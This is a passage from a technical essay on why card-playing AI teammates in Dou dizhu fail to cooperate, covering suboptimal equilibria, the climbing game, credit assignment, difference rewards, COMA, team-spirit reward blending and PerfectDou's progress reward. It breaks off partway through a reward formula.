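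Measuring the difference in win rate between two moves to within two percentage points takes about 4,800 independent playouts of each move when both rates are near 50 per cent. DouZero could complete these quickly because it does not search before it moves.

The total loss of win rate matters more than the number of missed moves. A program that often misses chances to help worth a tenth of a point has less to gain from better teamwork than one that occasionally loses a game it was winning. The same procedure would also detect the opposite mistake, such as a pass that leaves the lead with a partner whose hand is hopeless.

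Replacing a single teammate would instead test how far a pair's success depends on the partners knowing each other's habits. Two programs, A and B, can form four pairs of peasants: A with A, B with B, and two mixed pairs, one with A seated before the landlord and one with A seated after. Every pair would play the same deals against the same landlord. If each program contributed a fixed amount to the win rate in each seat, regardless of its partner, the matched pairs would have the same average win rate as the mixed pairs.

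Suppose the A pair wins 58 per cent of games, the B pair 50 per cent, and each mixed pair 51 per cent. The matched pairs average 54 per cent, three points more than the mixed pairs, and individual card skill cannot explain the difference. A difference of zero would be harder to interpret, because the partners could be ignoring each other or helping in ways any sensible partner can use, such as passing to a player who is about to go out.

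Two published experiments come close to this design. Zha and colleagues put DouZero, DeltaDou and the network that copies human players at the same table and had them bid for the landlord's role. They used 100,000 deals and played each deal six times with the programs in different seats. DouZero won 58.0 per cent of its games, DeltaDou 46.1 and the copying network 38.1. These figures add up to 142.2 per cent because both peasants count as winners when their side wins, so the peasants won 42.2 per cent of the games.

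DouZero thus came out ahead even though its partner was always a different program. But each of the three seats held a different program, so changing a peasant's partner also changed its landlord. You et al. had the same problem when they tested each of their agents with either two copies of RHCP or two copies of a random program in the other seats. The partner and the landlord changed together, so their results do not isolate the effect of the partner.

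Playouts measure only what a helping move is worth with the agent's current partner. If Ann's policy never answers Bo's low lead, the lead will fail in every playout, and Bo will appear to have been right not to try it. To find out what the pair could gain by changing together, the researcher would have to repeat the playouts with a partner that does answer.

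## When neither teammate can improve by changing alone

Teammates who share a reward can still end up cooperating poorly, because each learns the best response to how the other currently plays. Some helping moves help the team only if the partner is ready to use them, and the partner gains nothing by preparing for help it doesn't receive.

In game theory, a strategy is a best response if no other strategy would earn the player more, given how everyone else is playing. When every player's strategy is a best response to the others, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, and none of them can gain by changing alone. Teammates might still win more often by changing together, in which case the equilibrium is suboptimal.

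### A lead that needs a saved card

Suppose Ann can either save a middling card or discard it early in the game. If she saves it, she can play it if Bo leads low. Bo later chooses between leading low to feed Ann and trying to go out first. The invented numbers below are the peasants' chances of winning against a landlord with a fixed strategy.

| | Ann saves | Ann discards |
|---|---|---|
| Bo feeds | 0.9 | 0.2 |
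| Bo plays own hand | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Feeding Ann works very well if she has saved the card. If she has discarded it, Bo's low lead only gives the landlord an easy trick. But if she saves the card and Bo never feeds her, she is left with a card that is hard to play.

Bo feeding and Ann saving is an equilibrium, because the team's chance of winning would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 if only Bo changed and to 0.2 if only Ann changed. Bo playing for himself and Ann discarding is also an equilibrium, with a 0.6 chance of winning. That chance would fall to 0.2 if only Bo started feeding and to 0.5 if only Ann started saving, so they could reach 0.9 only by changing together.

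Each player's better choice depends on what the other tends to do. If Ann saves with probability *p*, feeding wins 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) of the time and playing Bo's own hand wins 0.5*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), so feeding is better when *p* is above 0.5. If Bo feeds with probability *q*, saving wins 0.9*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) of the time and discarding wins 0.2*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*), so saving is better when *q* is above 0.125.

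Suppose that early in training Ann saves only 20 per cent of the time. The pair then wins 34 per cent of games if Bo feeds and 58 per cent if Bo plays for oneself, so Bo learns not to feed. Once Bo feeds less than 12.5 per cent of the time, Ann does better by discarding. The pair ends up winning 60 per cent of games instead of 90 per cent.

This outcome also depends on how often Bo feeds at the start, because Ann may learn to save before Bo stops feeding. Suppose each player shifts five percentage points per round of training towards whichever choice currently wins more. If Bo starts by feeding 50 per cent of the time, Ann is saving 50 per cent of the time after six rounds, while Bo still feeds 20 per cent of the time, and the pair eventually reaches 0.9. If Bo starts at 30 per cent, he feeds only 10 per cent of the time after four rounds, when Ann saves only 40 per cent of the time, and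 the pair ends at 0.6.

*Securing Equal Share* (2024) reports that the result of self-play also depended on its starting point in small games with several players but no fixed teams. When self-play started near the boundary between the regions that lead to two different equilibria, it reached one or the other by chance.

In the pair that settled on a win rate of 0.6, Bo's reward is the team's reward and Bo's estimates are correct, though an observer might call Bo selfish. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, feeding a partner who always discards has a Q-value of −0.6, compared with +0.2 for playing for oneself. More games would make these estimates more precise without changing which is higher.

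Occasional experiments help little. If each player independently tried the other choice in 1 per cent of games, Bo would feed and the teammate would have saved a card in only about one game in 10,000. Bo's average result from feeding would rise only from 0.2 to 0.207.

This example is also fairly mild, because the better equilibrium is the safer one. Game theorists compare the safety of two equilibria by multiplying what each player would lose by leaving alone. The product is 0.28 for feeding and saving (0.4 × 0.7) and 0.04 for the worse equilibrium (0.4 × 0.1). The equilibrium with the larger product is called risk-dominant. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists a known failure in which noisy independent learners select the risk-dominant equilibrium even when another gives higher rewards. In Ann and Bo's game, noise would tend to favour good teamwork,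 so the players need an unlucky start to end up in the worse equilibrium. In other games, learners are drawn to the worse outcome from an even start.

### The climbing game

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied this problem with a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions at the same time and receive the same reward.

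| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent: B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| First agent: C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when both agents choose A. But early in training they choose almost at random, and A does badly on average with a random partner. The first agent averages −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C. The second averages −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C. Both therefore learn to choose C, which gives them 5.

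The agents then move away from C. While the first agent still chooses C, the second can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to B. The first can then raise it to 7 by switching to B too. Claus and Boutilier saw their agents make these moves and then stay at B. If either agent tries A alone, the reward drops from 7 to −30.

If the second agent divided its choices between A and B, A would be the first agent's best choice only if the second chose A more than about 77 per cent of the time. Below that, B or the safer C gives a higher average reward.

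*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this as relative overgeneralisation, in which agents are drawn to a worse equilibrium because its actions do better on average when paired with arbitrary partner actions. In card games, agents could learn a lead that does reasonably well with any partner instead of one that does very well with a partner who has prepared for it.

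Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners, which estimated only the value of their own actions, as DouZero's networks do, with joint-action learners, which estimated the value of every pair of actions and tracked how often their partner chose each action. The joint-action learners had much more information but did little better. Such a learner may correctly estimate that the reward is 11 when both agents choose A, and still avoid A because its partner has mostly chosen B.

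Claus and Boutilier also proved that both kinds of learner almost certainly end up in an equilibrium under suitable conditions, which include exploration that continues but becomes steadily rarer. This equilibrium is not guaranteed to be the best one, and rarer exploration makes the learners less likely to escape a bad one, since leaving usually takes several exploratory moves close together.

In a second game, Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty for failed cooperation. Two pairs of actions give a reward of 10, and a safe pair gives 2. The agents receive the penalty if each chooses its action from a different one of the two better pairs. With a partner who acts at random, the safe action has the highest average reward whenever the penalty is worse than −8. At −100, Claus and Boutilier considered it virtually certain that the agents would settle on the safe pair. As the penalty approached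 zero, the agents more often reached one of the pairs worth 10.

This game is also difficult because two pairs of actions tie for best, and the agents have to choose the same pair. Claus and Boutilier tried having the joint-action learners value each action as if the partner would match it perfectly. This optimistic rule did badly because the agents could aim for different pairs. When Claus and Boutilier weighted the optimism by how likely the partner was to match, the agents reached one of the best pairs every time.

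Later learning methods still have trouble with the climbing game. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares agents whose value estimates use only their own information with agents whose estimates use the whole team's information during training. Over 50 runs of each method, both settled on the third action rather than the pair worth 11. The expected policy updates were the same for both methods, so the extra information did not help the agents find the better pair. To reach it, they need something else, such as a method that changes both teammates' strategies together.

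### Self-play between two teams

In Dou dizhu, the peasants also face a landlord who keeps learning. The landlord might learn to exploit a worse team strategy and so force the peasants to find a better one. *Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this pressure is not always enough in games between two teams where teammates share a reward and one team's gain is the other's loss.

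In a local equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A global equilibrium also requires that no team can gain even if all its members change strategy together. Every global equilibrium is therefore local, but a team in a local equilibrium may still be able to gain if its members change together.

Their simplest demonstration is a version of rock-paper-scissors with two players on each team. Each player chooses 0 or 1. Two 0s make Rock, two 1s make Scissors, and one of each makes Paper. (The published statement of the rule swaps Paper and Scissors, but the analysis depends on this version.)

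Suppose all four players choose 1, so both teams play Scissors and draw. If one player switches to 0, that player's team plays Paper and loses, but if both teammates switch, they play Rock and win. Neither teammate can find the winning change alone, even though the opponents' Scissors is easy to beat.

Xu and colleagues trained agents on this game by self-play and by fictitious self-play, which also trains agents against their past versions. Under both methods, the agents ended up always playing Scissors. The opposing team was stuck in the same way, so playing against it gave them no incentive to change.

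They found a similar trap in a larger game where players can seek rewards, attack or defend. If two teammates attack together and no one on the other team defends, the other team loses all its rewards. A player who attacks alone gains nothing and gives up the reward it could have sought. Self-play agents almost always all ended up seeking the highest reward, with none attacking or defending.

Xu and colleagues also prove a more general result, using another game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. Teams have *N* members, and a team does best when all of them choose 0. If even one member chooses 1, its teammates usually do better by choosing 1 too. For a broad class of learning methods that increasingly favour actions with higher past values, training cannot reach the best outcome if, for every player, the initial chance that all its teammates choose 0 is at most

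1/(*N* + 1 + 2*C* + *ε*).

Here *C* is the reward for a team of all 0s against a team of all 1s, and *ε* is a much smaller reward. With random starting policies, the probability of failure approaches 1 as teams get larger.

The result is much weaker for a two-player team like the peasants. Take a team of ten in which each player starts by choosing 0 half the time, with *C* equal to 1. The chance that a player's nine teammates all choose 0 is 1 in 512, far below the threshold of about 1 in 13, so training must fail. On a team of two, a player's only teammate chooses 0 half the time, which is above the threshold because the threshold is always below one third. The theorem therefore does not rule out success. The rock-paper-scissors example shows that teams of two can still get stuck, but the theorem does not show that they usually do.

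Of these experiments, the most similar to Dou dizhu is a battle on a grid between two teams of three, because it has many steps and the agents use neural networks. Agents trained by self-play learned to stand at the edge of the map and attack towards the enemy without advancing. Xu and colleagues explain this as a local equilibrium, in which a player who advances alone faces three opponents and is likely to die, while three advancing together could win.

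For each set of agents, researchers trained an opposing team specifically to beat it and measured how much that team could gain. The opposing team gained 28.7 against agents trained by self-play and 10.6 against agents trained by the researchers' own method, which trains a second group of agents to exploit the first. Self-play scored 782 on the Elo scale, which rates players from their results against one another, and the researchers' method scored 1,832. These figures are averages over only three training runs.

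Trapped teammates may account for only part of that gap. Fictitious self-play, which did not solve the problem in rock-paper-scissors, reached an Elo rating of 1,627. Much of the improvement in rating therefore came from training against a wider range of opponents, not from a remedy aimed at teammates. Fictitious self-play did less to reduce the gain available to a specially trained opponent, which fell to 21.2. The larger remaining difference on that measure fits better with a fault in teamwork.

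### When chance points both agents the wrong way

In the climbing game, the average results early in training favour the wrong action. In *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, Corrado and Hanna (2025) asked whether agents can still learn the wrong action when the averages favour the right one. They studied policy-gradient methods, which learn from one batch of play at a time.

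In one example, two agents each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 12. If both choose B, each gets 2. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 6. Their rewards are unequal when their choices differ, but both get their highest reward when both choose A. When both choose at random, choosing A earns an agent 6 on average and choosing B earns 4, so both should move towards A.

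Suppose they play four times. The first agent chooses A, B, A, B while the second chooses B, A, B, A. Each agent has tried both actions twice, as expected, but they have never chosen the same action in the same game. In this batch A always earned 0 and B always earned 6, so both agents become more likely to choose B.

Corrado and Hanna call this joint sampling error, meaning that the pairs of actions in the data occur in different proportions from those the policies would produce on average. The error can occur without such a neat pattern. If both agents choose at random, nearly a third of batches of four plays contain no case of both choosing A, and in those batches A never earns anything. Larger batches reduce the error, but if an early batch moves the agents far enough towards B, the true averages may then favour B as well.

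Corrado and Hanna's remedy, CoSER, uses a central program to choose the agents' actions during data collection, favouring pairs of actions that have come up too rarely. The agents still learn separate policies, which they use on their own afterwards. Corrado and Hanna compared CoSER with ordinary sampling and with a method that corrects each agent's choices separately.

The experiments used all 21 structurally distinct two-action games in which both agents prefer the same outcome, versions of Claus and Boutilier's two games, and three tasks on a grid. In the grid tasks, two agents had to push a boulder together, collect food together, or reach the same corner at the same moment. An agent that tried alone received a penalty.

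With the original rewards, uncooperative actions had better average results at the start of training in most of these games. Corrado and Hanna therefore changed the rewards where necessary. For example, they cut the penalty for pushing the boulder alone from −0.1 to −0.02, and set the penalty in Claus and Boutilier's second game at −7, just mild enough for the risky actions to have the higher average. After these changes, agents that began by choosing randomly would have moved towards cooperation if they had estimated the averages accurately.

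They trained each method 100 times on each game. In the three grid tasks, CoSER raised the success rate over ordinary sampling by the following amounts:

| Task | Steps per batch | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the corner together | 256 | 15 percentage points |
| Pushing the boulder | 4,096 | 19 percentage points |
| Collecting food | 2,048 | 10 percentage points |

Correcting each agent's choices separately helped slightly in the food task, did not help in the boulder task, and lowered success by 20 points in the corner task. Ordinary sampling already succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time in 18 of the 21 two-action games. Only CoSER consistently found the best outcome in the other three and in the adapted climbing and penalty games.

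Sampling error alone can therefore start agents toward the worse outcome, including in games where they share the same reward. But Corrado and Hanna had to adjust the rewards to isolate this effect. In the original versions, the averages favoured the wrong actions, so better sampling would only have helped the agents estimate those averages more accurately.

It is hard to say how much this matters in Dou dizhu. The finding concerns policy-gradient methods, which the recent program VRPO uses but DouZero does not. Corrado and Hanna also trained their agents for fewer than 100,000 steps. DouZero averages over far more play, so one misleading batch should matter less. But the random deals add a lot of noise, and the same position rarely comes up twice. CoSER would be hard to use in such a game because it corrects the data only when agents return to similar situations, and the number of joint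 actions grows quickly with the number of agents and moves.

### Why many helping moves escape the trap

In most of these small games, players act at the same time and cannot see what their teammates are choosing. Dou dizhu players take turns and see every card played, so they can make many helping moves without agreeing on them beforehand.

When Ann has one card left and Bo leads low, she wins at once by playing her card if it beats the lead. She doesn't need to know that Bo meant to help. Her network can learn this play from any game in which she can go out this way, whoever led. Bo can then learn that low leads work. DouZero appears to have learned to lead low, since it gives the 3 a high Q-value in the ending discussed earlier. Passing on a teammate's card can work the same way, because a teammate who keeps the lead and can go out needs no special habit to do so.

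The trap arises only if a player must give something up to prepare for the help before it arrives, as Ann does when she saves a card in the feed-and-save example. Even then, the deal may leave Ann with a suitable card without her trying to save one. If this happened in 60 per cent of hands, feeding would already be the better choice for Bo, and the worse equilibrium would disappear. Once Bo fed regularly, Ann would gain by saving a card in the other hands too.

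Suboptimal equilibria are more likely when partners need a shared habit that they rarely develop by chance. For instance, a player might lead low to signal which type of combination their partner should keep, but this works only if the partner has learned to read the signal. Guandan allows more of these habits because it has larger hands and more types of combination.

No published study appears to show that Dou dizhu agents are stuck in this way. A researcher could check using the earlier test with matched and mixed pairs, by training one new peasant to prepare for a certain kind of help and the other to offer it. If each new peasant lowered the win rate when paired with an old one, but the two new peasants together raised it, the original pair would have been in a suboptimal equilibrium.

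## Late rewards and hidden hands

An agent may fail to learn a helping move even when the move would raise the team's win rate given how the partner currently plays, because the move's effect is small compared with everything else that decides a game. The only reward comes after dozens of moves by three or four players, and it depends heavily on the deal. This makes it hard to tell which move by which player caused the result, a problem researchers call credit assignment. The agent also cannot see its partner's cards when deciding whether to help.

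### How many games it takes to notice a good pass

Suppose that in some situation letting a partner's card stand wins 51 per cent of games and beating it wins 50 per cent. With rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected reward is 0.02 for passing and 0 for beating the card. The learner has to detect that difference of 0.02 from results that are always either +1 or −1.

When a side wins about half its games, the standard deviation of one result is 1. An average over *n* games then has a standard error of 1/√*n*, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*). For a difference of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, *n* must be 20,000 games for each move. The better move then has the higher average about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent with 200 games for each move.

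The number of games needed to detect a move's benefit is inversely proportional to the square of the gain in win rate. A move that adds five percentage points takes about 800 games, and one that adds ten takes about 200. Agents should therefore learn help that adds a lot to the win rate, such as leading a low card to a partner with one card left, long before they learn the value of an early pass that adds one percentage point.

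Training also doesn't try both moves equally often. If an agent moves at random 1 per cent of the time, as DouZero does, and has ten legal moves, it tries each move it doesn't currently prefer about once in every 1,000 visits to the situation. If it learns nothing from similar situations, it needs about 10 million visits to compare the two moves. This is half the number needed to try the less-preferred move 20,000 times, and it is enough because the preferred move has by then had so many trials that its average is almost exact. For the hand with 391 legal combinations, the agent would need about 390 million visits.

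No situation recurs that often. Zha and colleagues cite an estimate that Dou dizhu has up to 10⁸³ information sets, each a group of game states that the player to move cannot tell apart.

Moving the reward closer to the decision did not clearly help DouZero. Zha and colleagues tested this by building a version that learns with SARSA, a method in which the network learns each move's value from its own estimate for the next move. A win therefore affects the estimates for earlier moves one step at a time. Deep Monte Carlo learned slightly faster, although they ran the comparison only once.

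### Sharing evidence between situations

A neural network makes the problem manageable because it tends to give similar inputs similar values. When passing works for a player whose partner has three cards left, the network also raises its estimate for passing in thousands of other deals. If the network treats 1,000 variants of a situation as one, each variant needs only 20,000 visits instead of 20 million.

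Zha and colleagues write that Monte Carlo training can generate thousands of samples per second. Even 1,000 decisions a second would give 2.6 billion in 30 days, so a type of situation that made up one decision in 130 would come up 20 million times. DouZero therefore trains long enough to learn a one-point gain in common types of situation, but perhaps not in rare ones. This estimate is generous because the players keep changing during training, so older results come from games with partners and opponents who no longer play the same way.

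Sharing estimates across situations can also hide the value of a helping move. Suppose passing gains six percentage points in 40 per cent of the situations that the network treats as alike, and loses four points in the other 60 per cent. The average gain is 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, so the network estimates no advantage from passing in any of these situations. More games will not correct this until the network also learns to tell the two groups apart.

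### A partner's mistakes count too

A team reward gives the peasants the same interests, but it also makes each peasant's reward depend on the other's play. If Bo makes a good pass but Ann then blunders and they lose, the pass gets −1. Bo can also get +1 for pointlessly beating Ann's king if Ann then rescues the game with a bomb.

In a constructed example, Bo can either pass or beat Ann's card. Beating it wins 60 per cent of games. Passing wins 70 per cent if Ann follows it up correctly and 30 per cent if she errs. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, passing wins 66 per cent overall, so it is the better move even though more than a third of Bo's passes end in a loss.

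If Ann errs more than 25 per cent of the time, passing really is worse. If Bo trains with Ann while she errs this often, Bo correctly learns not to pass, and when she improves, Bo has to rediscover passing through occasional random trials. Unlike the pair in the feed-and-save example, these two are not stuck, because passing is now the better choice without any further change by Ann. But if Ann's error rate settles at 22.5 per cent, passing is ahead by only one point, and Bo needs millions of visits to detect the difference.

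*Gradient-Protected Value Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Dou and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the effect in a small game with the same trap as the climbing game. Whenever the second agent doesn't choose its action from the best pair, training lowers the value of the first agent's correct action.

Their remedy gives less weight to such samples. It groups similar situations and looks for the joint action with the highest estimated return in each group. It then reduces the weight of samples in which only part of the team took that action, if those samples also push the estimates the opposite way.

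This would be hard to copy in DouZero. When the training target is the final result of a game, almost every move wins (+1) at least once across a large group of situations, so the highest result doesn't identify the best move. A player may also make a good pass and still lose because of the deal. If training gave less weight to those losses as well as the ones the partner caused, the network would overvalue passing.

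### Comparing a move with its alternatives

Another approach is to reward an agent for the difference its own action made. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, proposed an early version, which they named the "wonderful life utility" after the Frank Capra film in which a man learns what the world would have been like without him. Later researchers use the name difference reward. In the notation of Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, agent *a* receives

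*D*ᵃ = *r*(*s*, **u**) − *r*(*s*, (**u**⁻ᵃ, *c*ᵃ)).

Here *s* is the situation, **u** lists all the agents' actions, and *r* is the team's reward. The second term keeps the other agents' actions, **u**⁻ᵃ, but replaces agent *a*'s action with a default action, *c*ᵃ. Agent *a* cannot affect this term, so anything it does to raise *D*ᵃ raises the team's reward by the same amount.

Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on 168 agents who each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with *x* visitors is worth *x*e^(−*x*/6) to the group, which peaks at six visitors. If a seventh arrives, the night's value falls from 2.21 to 2.18. An equal share of that value would give the newcomer a reward of 0.31, whereas the difference reward is about −0.03. The team reward falls by the same amount, but that small change is mixed with the effects of the 167 other agents' choices.

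Equal shares produced poor results that got worse over time, because the agents' interests conflicted. Both the team reward and the difference reward eventually led to the best outcome, but the team reward was much slower. When only one night counted, the team reward took 1,250 simulated weeks, about five times as long as the difference reward. When all seven nights counted equally, it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long.

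However, the team reward worked well with few agents, and a peasant has only one partner. The noise that hides the benefit of a good pass in Dou dizhu therefore probably comes more from the deal and the length of the game than from the number of teammates.

The choice of default action can be awkward. Tumer and Wolpert (2003), in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, show that one can subtract any quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own action and the agent's interests will still match the team's. One of their choices is the average team reward over the actions the agent might have taken. Foerster and colleagues built a similar average into COMA, a policy-gradient method, where it serves as a counterfactual baseline:

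*A*ᵃ(*s*, **u**) = *Q*(*s*, **u**) − Σ π(*u*′) *Q*(*s*, (**u**⁻ᵃ, *u*′)).

The sum runs over every action *u*′ open to agent *a*, and π(*u*′) is the probability of that action under the agent's policy. During training, a central network receives the full situation and supplies the Q-values. The agents don't need this network after training.

In the ending where Bo can pass on Ann's king or play the ace, passing leads to +1 and the ace to −1. If Bo's policy passes 25 per cent of the time, the baseline is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5. Passing then scores 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5 and the ace scores −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5, so training makes passing more likely. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the baseline doesn't bias learning because it doesn't depend on the move chosen. It can only make the updates less noisy.

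Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four small battles in the video game StarCraft, with 35 training runs for each method. They compared it with an otherwise identical method that used an ordinary baseline, the estimated value of the situation.

| Battle | Ordinary baseline | Counterfactual baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 83% | 87% |
| 5 marines | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 76% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 39% | 47% |

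The counterfactual baseline won more often in all four battles, though no single gap is much larger than its margin of error.

COMA's baseline is less useful in a card game. StarCraft units act at the same time, so it helps to hold the other units' actions fixed while varying one unit's action. In Dou dizhu only one player moves at a time, so the formula reduces to the Q-value of the chosen move minus the average Q-value of that player's options. DouZero already picks moves by comparing their Q-values, and subtracting the same number from all of them wouldn't change their order.

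Replaying the game is more promising. Foerster and colleagues point out that StarCraft cannot be reset to an exact earlier state, but that simpler simulators can, which lets researchers compute difference rewards by running extra simulations. A Dou dizhu program can do the same by restoring the deal and trying the other move. All three policies then have to play on from the new position instead of repeating their original moves, because if Bo plays the ace, Ann never gets to lead her pair of threes.

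Replays remove much of the luck of the deal. Suppose a pass turns a loss into a win in 2 per cent of deals, turns a win into a loss in 1 per cent, and changes nothing in the rest. The win rate again rises by one point, but the difference between the two playouts of a deal is now zero in 97 per cent of deals, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. Detecting the gain at two standard errors takes about 1,200 deals, or 2,400 playouts, instead of 40,000 independent games.

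Zha and colleagues use a related method to compare programs, in which each pair plays every deal twice, swapping sides. They don't use replays in training, where the saving would be smaller than it looks because a pair of playouts tests only one decision, while an ordinary game gives a result for every move in it.

### Free-riding in teams of language models

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to language models in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, training pairs of models to solve mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, writes out its reasoning, and the other, the Solver, reads it and gives the final answer. Under a shared reward, a Thinker whose reasoning was useless still gets full credit whenever the Solver is right. The paper argues that this can encourage free-riding.

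Its method, CCPO, has the Solver answer the problem again without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is the reward for the joint answer minus the reward for the solo answer. This credit is zero if the Solver is right both with and without the Thinker's text, and negative if the Solver is right only without it.

With one training method, CCPO beat the shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, for all four base models. The largest gain was 11 more problems solved, and each result comes from a single training run. CCPO also used more computation. Results on other problem sets were mixed. With a second training method, one pair scored lower on MATH500 under CCPO (84.4 per cent) than under the shared reward (87.0 per cent).

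The experiment didn't measure free-riding directly. Removing the Thinker lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points for three of the base models trained with CCPO, so those Thinkers were contributing something. Without the same test on pairs trained with a shared reward, it's unclear whether their Thinkers contributed less.

The paper's analysis suggests that this free-riding is a fault in learning, not a conflict of interest. Under the conditions it assumes, subtracting the solo result leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged. A shared reward therefore doesn't favour idleness on average, but it does reward whatever the Thinker happened to write before a correct answer. Similarly, a peasant whose partner has an unbeatable hand gets +1 for every move, good or bad.

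### Helping a partner whose cards are hidden

Whether a player should pass can depend on a teammate's hidden cards. Suppose Ann has played a king, the landlord has passed, and Ann's teammate Bo can pass or play an ace. Ann has six cards left. She may hold a 4 and the straight 7-8-9-10-J, which she could play in two turns. Or she may hold 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and J, which she would have to play one at a time. The table gives invented win rates for the peasants.

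| | Ann has the straight | Ann has six odd cards |
|---|---|---|
| Bo passes | 80% | 30% |
| Bo plays the ace | 55% | 55% |

If Ann has the straight with probability *p*, passing wins 0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) of the time, which is more than 55 per cent when *p* is above 0.5. If *p* is 0.4, passing wins only 50 per cent of the time, and Bo should play the ace.

Ann's earlier plays are evidence about her hand. Suppose the landlord led a 6 a few turns ago and Ann passed. With the straight, she would have had to break it up or spend her king to beat the 6, so she passes 90 per cent of the time. With the odd cards, she would usually be glad to get rid of the 7, and passes only 30 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she has the straight is now

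(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36/0.54 = 2/3.

Passing on her king now wins about 63 per cent of games, so Bo should pass.

If Bo ignored Ann's earlier play, Bo would always use the ace and win 55 per cent of these deals. Taking her play into account would raise that to 59.5 per cent, and seeing her cards would raise it to 65 per cent. Even perfect reasoning about the earlier play would close less than half of the ten-point gap.

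Deep Monte Carlo needs no separate step for this reasoning. Ann will have been dealt the straight in two thirds of the training games in which she passed on the 6, so the average result of Bo's pass in those games will approach the right value. But the network has to distinguish those games from the ones in which she beat the 6, which leaves fewer games to learn from in each group. DouZero's inputs also limit how far back this can go, because they omit any pass made more than 15 moves ago, about five turns per player.

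Ann's pass on the 6 is evidence about her hand only after she has learned to keep straights together. Early in training she plays almost at random, so she passes about equally often with either hand, *p* stays at 0.4, and the ace is the right play.

Zha and colleagues cite an estimate that an average information set in Dou dizhu contains up to 10²³ arrangements of the hidden cards, compared with 10⁴ in no-limit Texas hold'em.

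Hidden cards complicate the replays described above, because a sound decision can turn out badly in a single deal. The program has to average over many deals that fit what Bo knew, as in the earlier test for missed helping moves. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a method of this kind for language-model agents that must decide whether to ask for information. The method constructs several hidden states that look identical to the agent and replays each one with and without the question.

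A refusal to help can therefore look selfish and still be correct. When Bo plays the ace at *p* = 0.4, Ann has the straight in four deals out of ten. In those deals, anyone looking at all the hands would see that Bo stopped a fellow peasant who was about to win. Playing the ace is still the choice that wins most often for the team, given what Bo could know.

Playing the ace after Ann passed on the 6 is a real failure to cooperate, because it loses the team about eight percentage points. Bo's network may not have learned what her pass implies about her hand, or it may recognise the hand but undervalue what she can do with the lead. More training games of the same kind could correct either error, as long as the network's inputs still include her pass.

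## Changing the reward

An agent that gets only one noisy result at the end of each game might learn faster if training also rewarded it during the game. These extra rewards can show sooner which moves work, but they can also lead the agent to pursue something other than winning.

### Blending individual and team reward

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight each other. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a setting called "team spirit", written τ, that controlled how far the heroes shared their rewards. If ρᵢ is hero *i*'s own reward and ρ̄ is the average over all five, hero *i* receives

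*r*ᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same amount. OpenAI's researchers wanted τ at 1 so that the heroes would play for the team, but found that lower values made early training less noisy. Each hero could then learn to fight before handling rewards that depended on its four teammates.

Sharing rewards adds noise. Suppose the heroes' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, and an action affects only the reward of the hero who takes it. Averaging over five heroes divides the action's effect by five but the noise only by √5, so detecting the effect takes five times as many games as it would without sharing. With two teammates, it would take only twice as many.

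Every hero received the full reward for winning a match, whatever the value of τ. Team spirit only redistributed the rewards that individual heroes earned during the match. DouZero's peasants earn no rewards until the game ends, and then both get the same one, so averaging their rewards would change nothing.

To use team spirit in Dou dizhu, a designer would first have to add an individual reward, such as 1 point for going out first. In the earlier example, where feeding a teammate raised the team's win rate from 60 to 90 per cent, feeding would then raise a peasant's expected reward only if τ was above 8/11 (about 0.73). This threshold is higher than the earlier 4/7 because averaging gives each peasant only half a point for a team win.

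Starting with a low τ might help a peasant learn to manage its own hand. But its partner would be learning at the same time, and the two could settle into the worse equilibrium of the feed-and-save example and stay there even after the designer raised τ to 1.

### PerfectDou's reward for progress

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PerfectDou*, kept a final reward based on points and added payments during the game. Their program calculates *N*, the smallest number of plays that would empty a hand if nobody interfered. A hand of 3-3, 7-8-9-10-J and a king, for example, has an *N* of 3. The peasants' advantage at time *t* is

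Adv(*t*) = *N*(landlord) − min(*N*(peasant 1), *N*(peasant 2)),

and each change in it earns a payment:

- landlord: −1.0 × (Adv(*t*) − Adv(*t* − 1)) × *l*
- each peasant: 0.5 × (Adv(*t*) − Adv(*t* − 1)) × *l*

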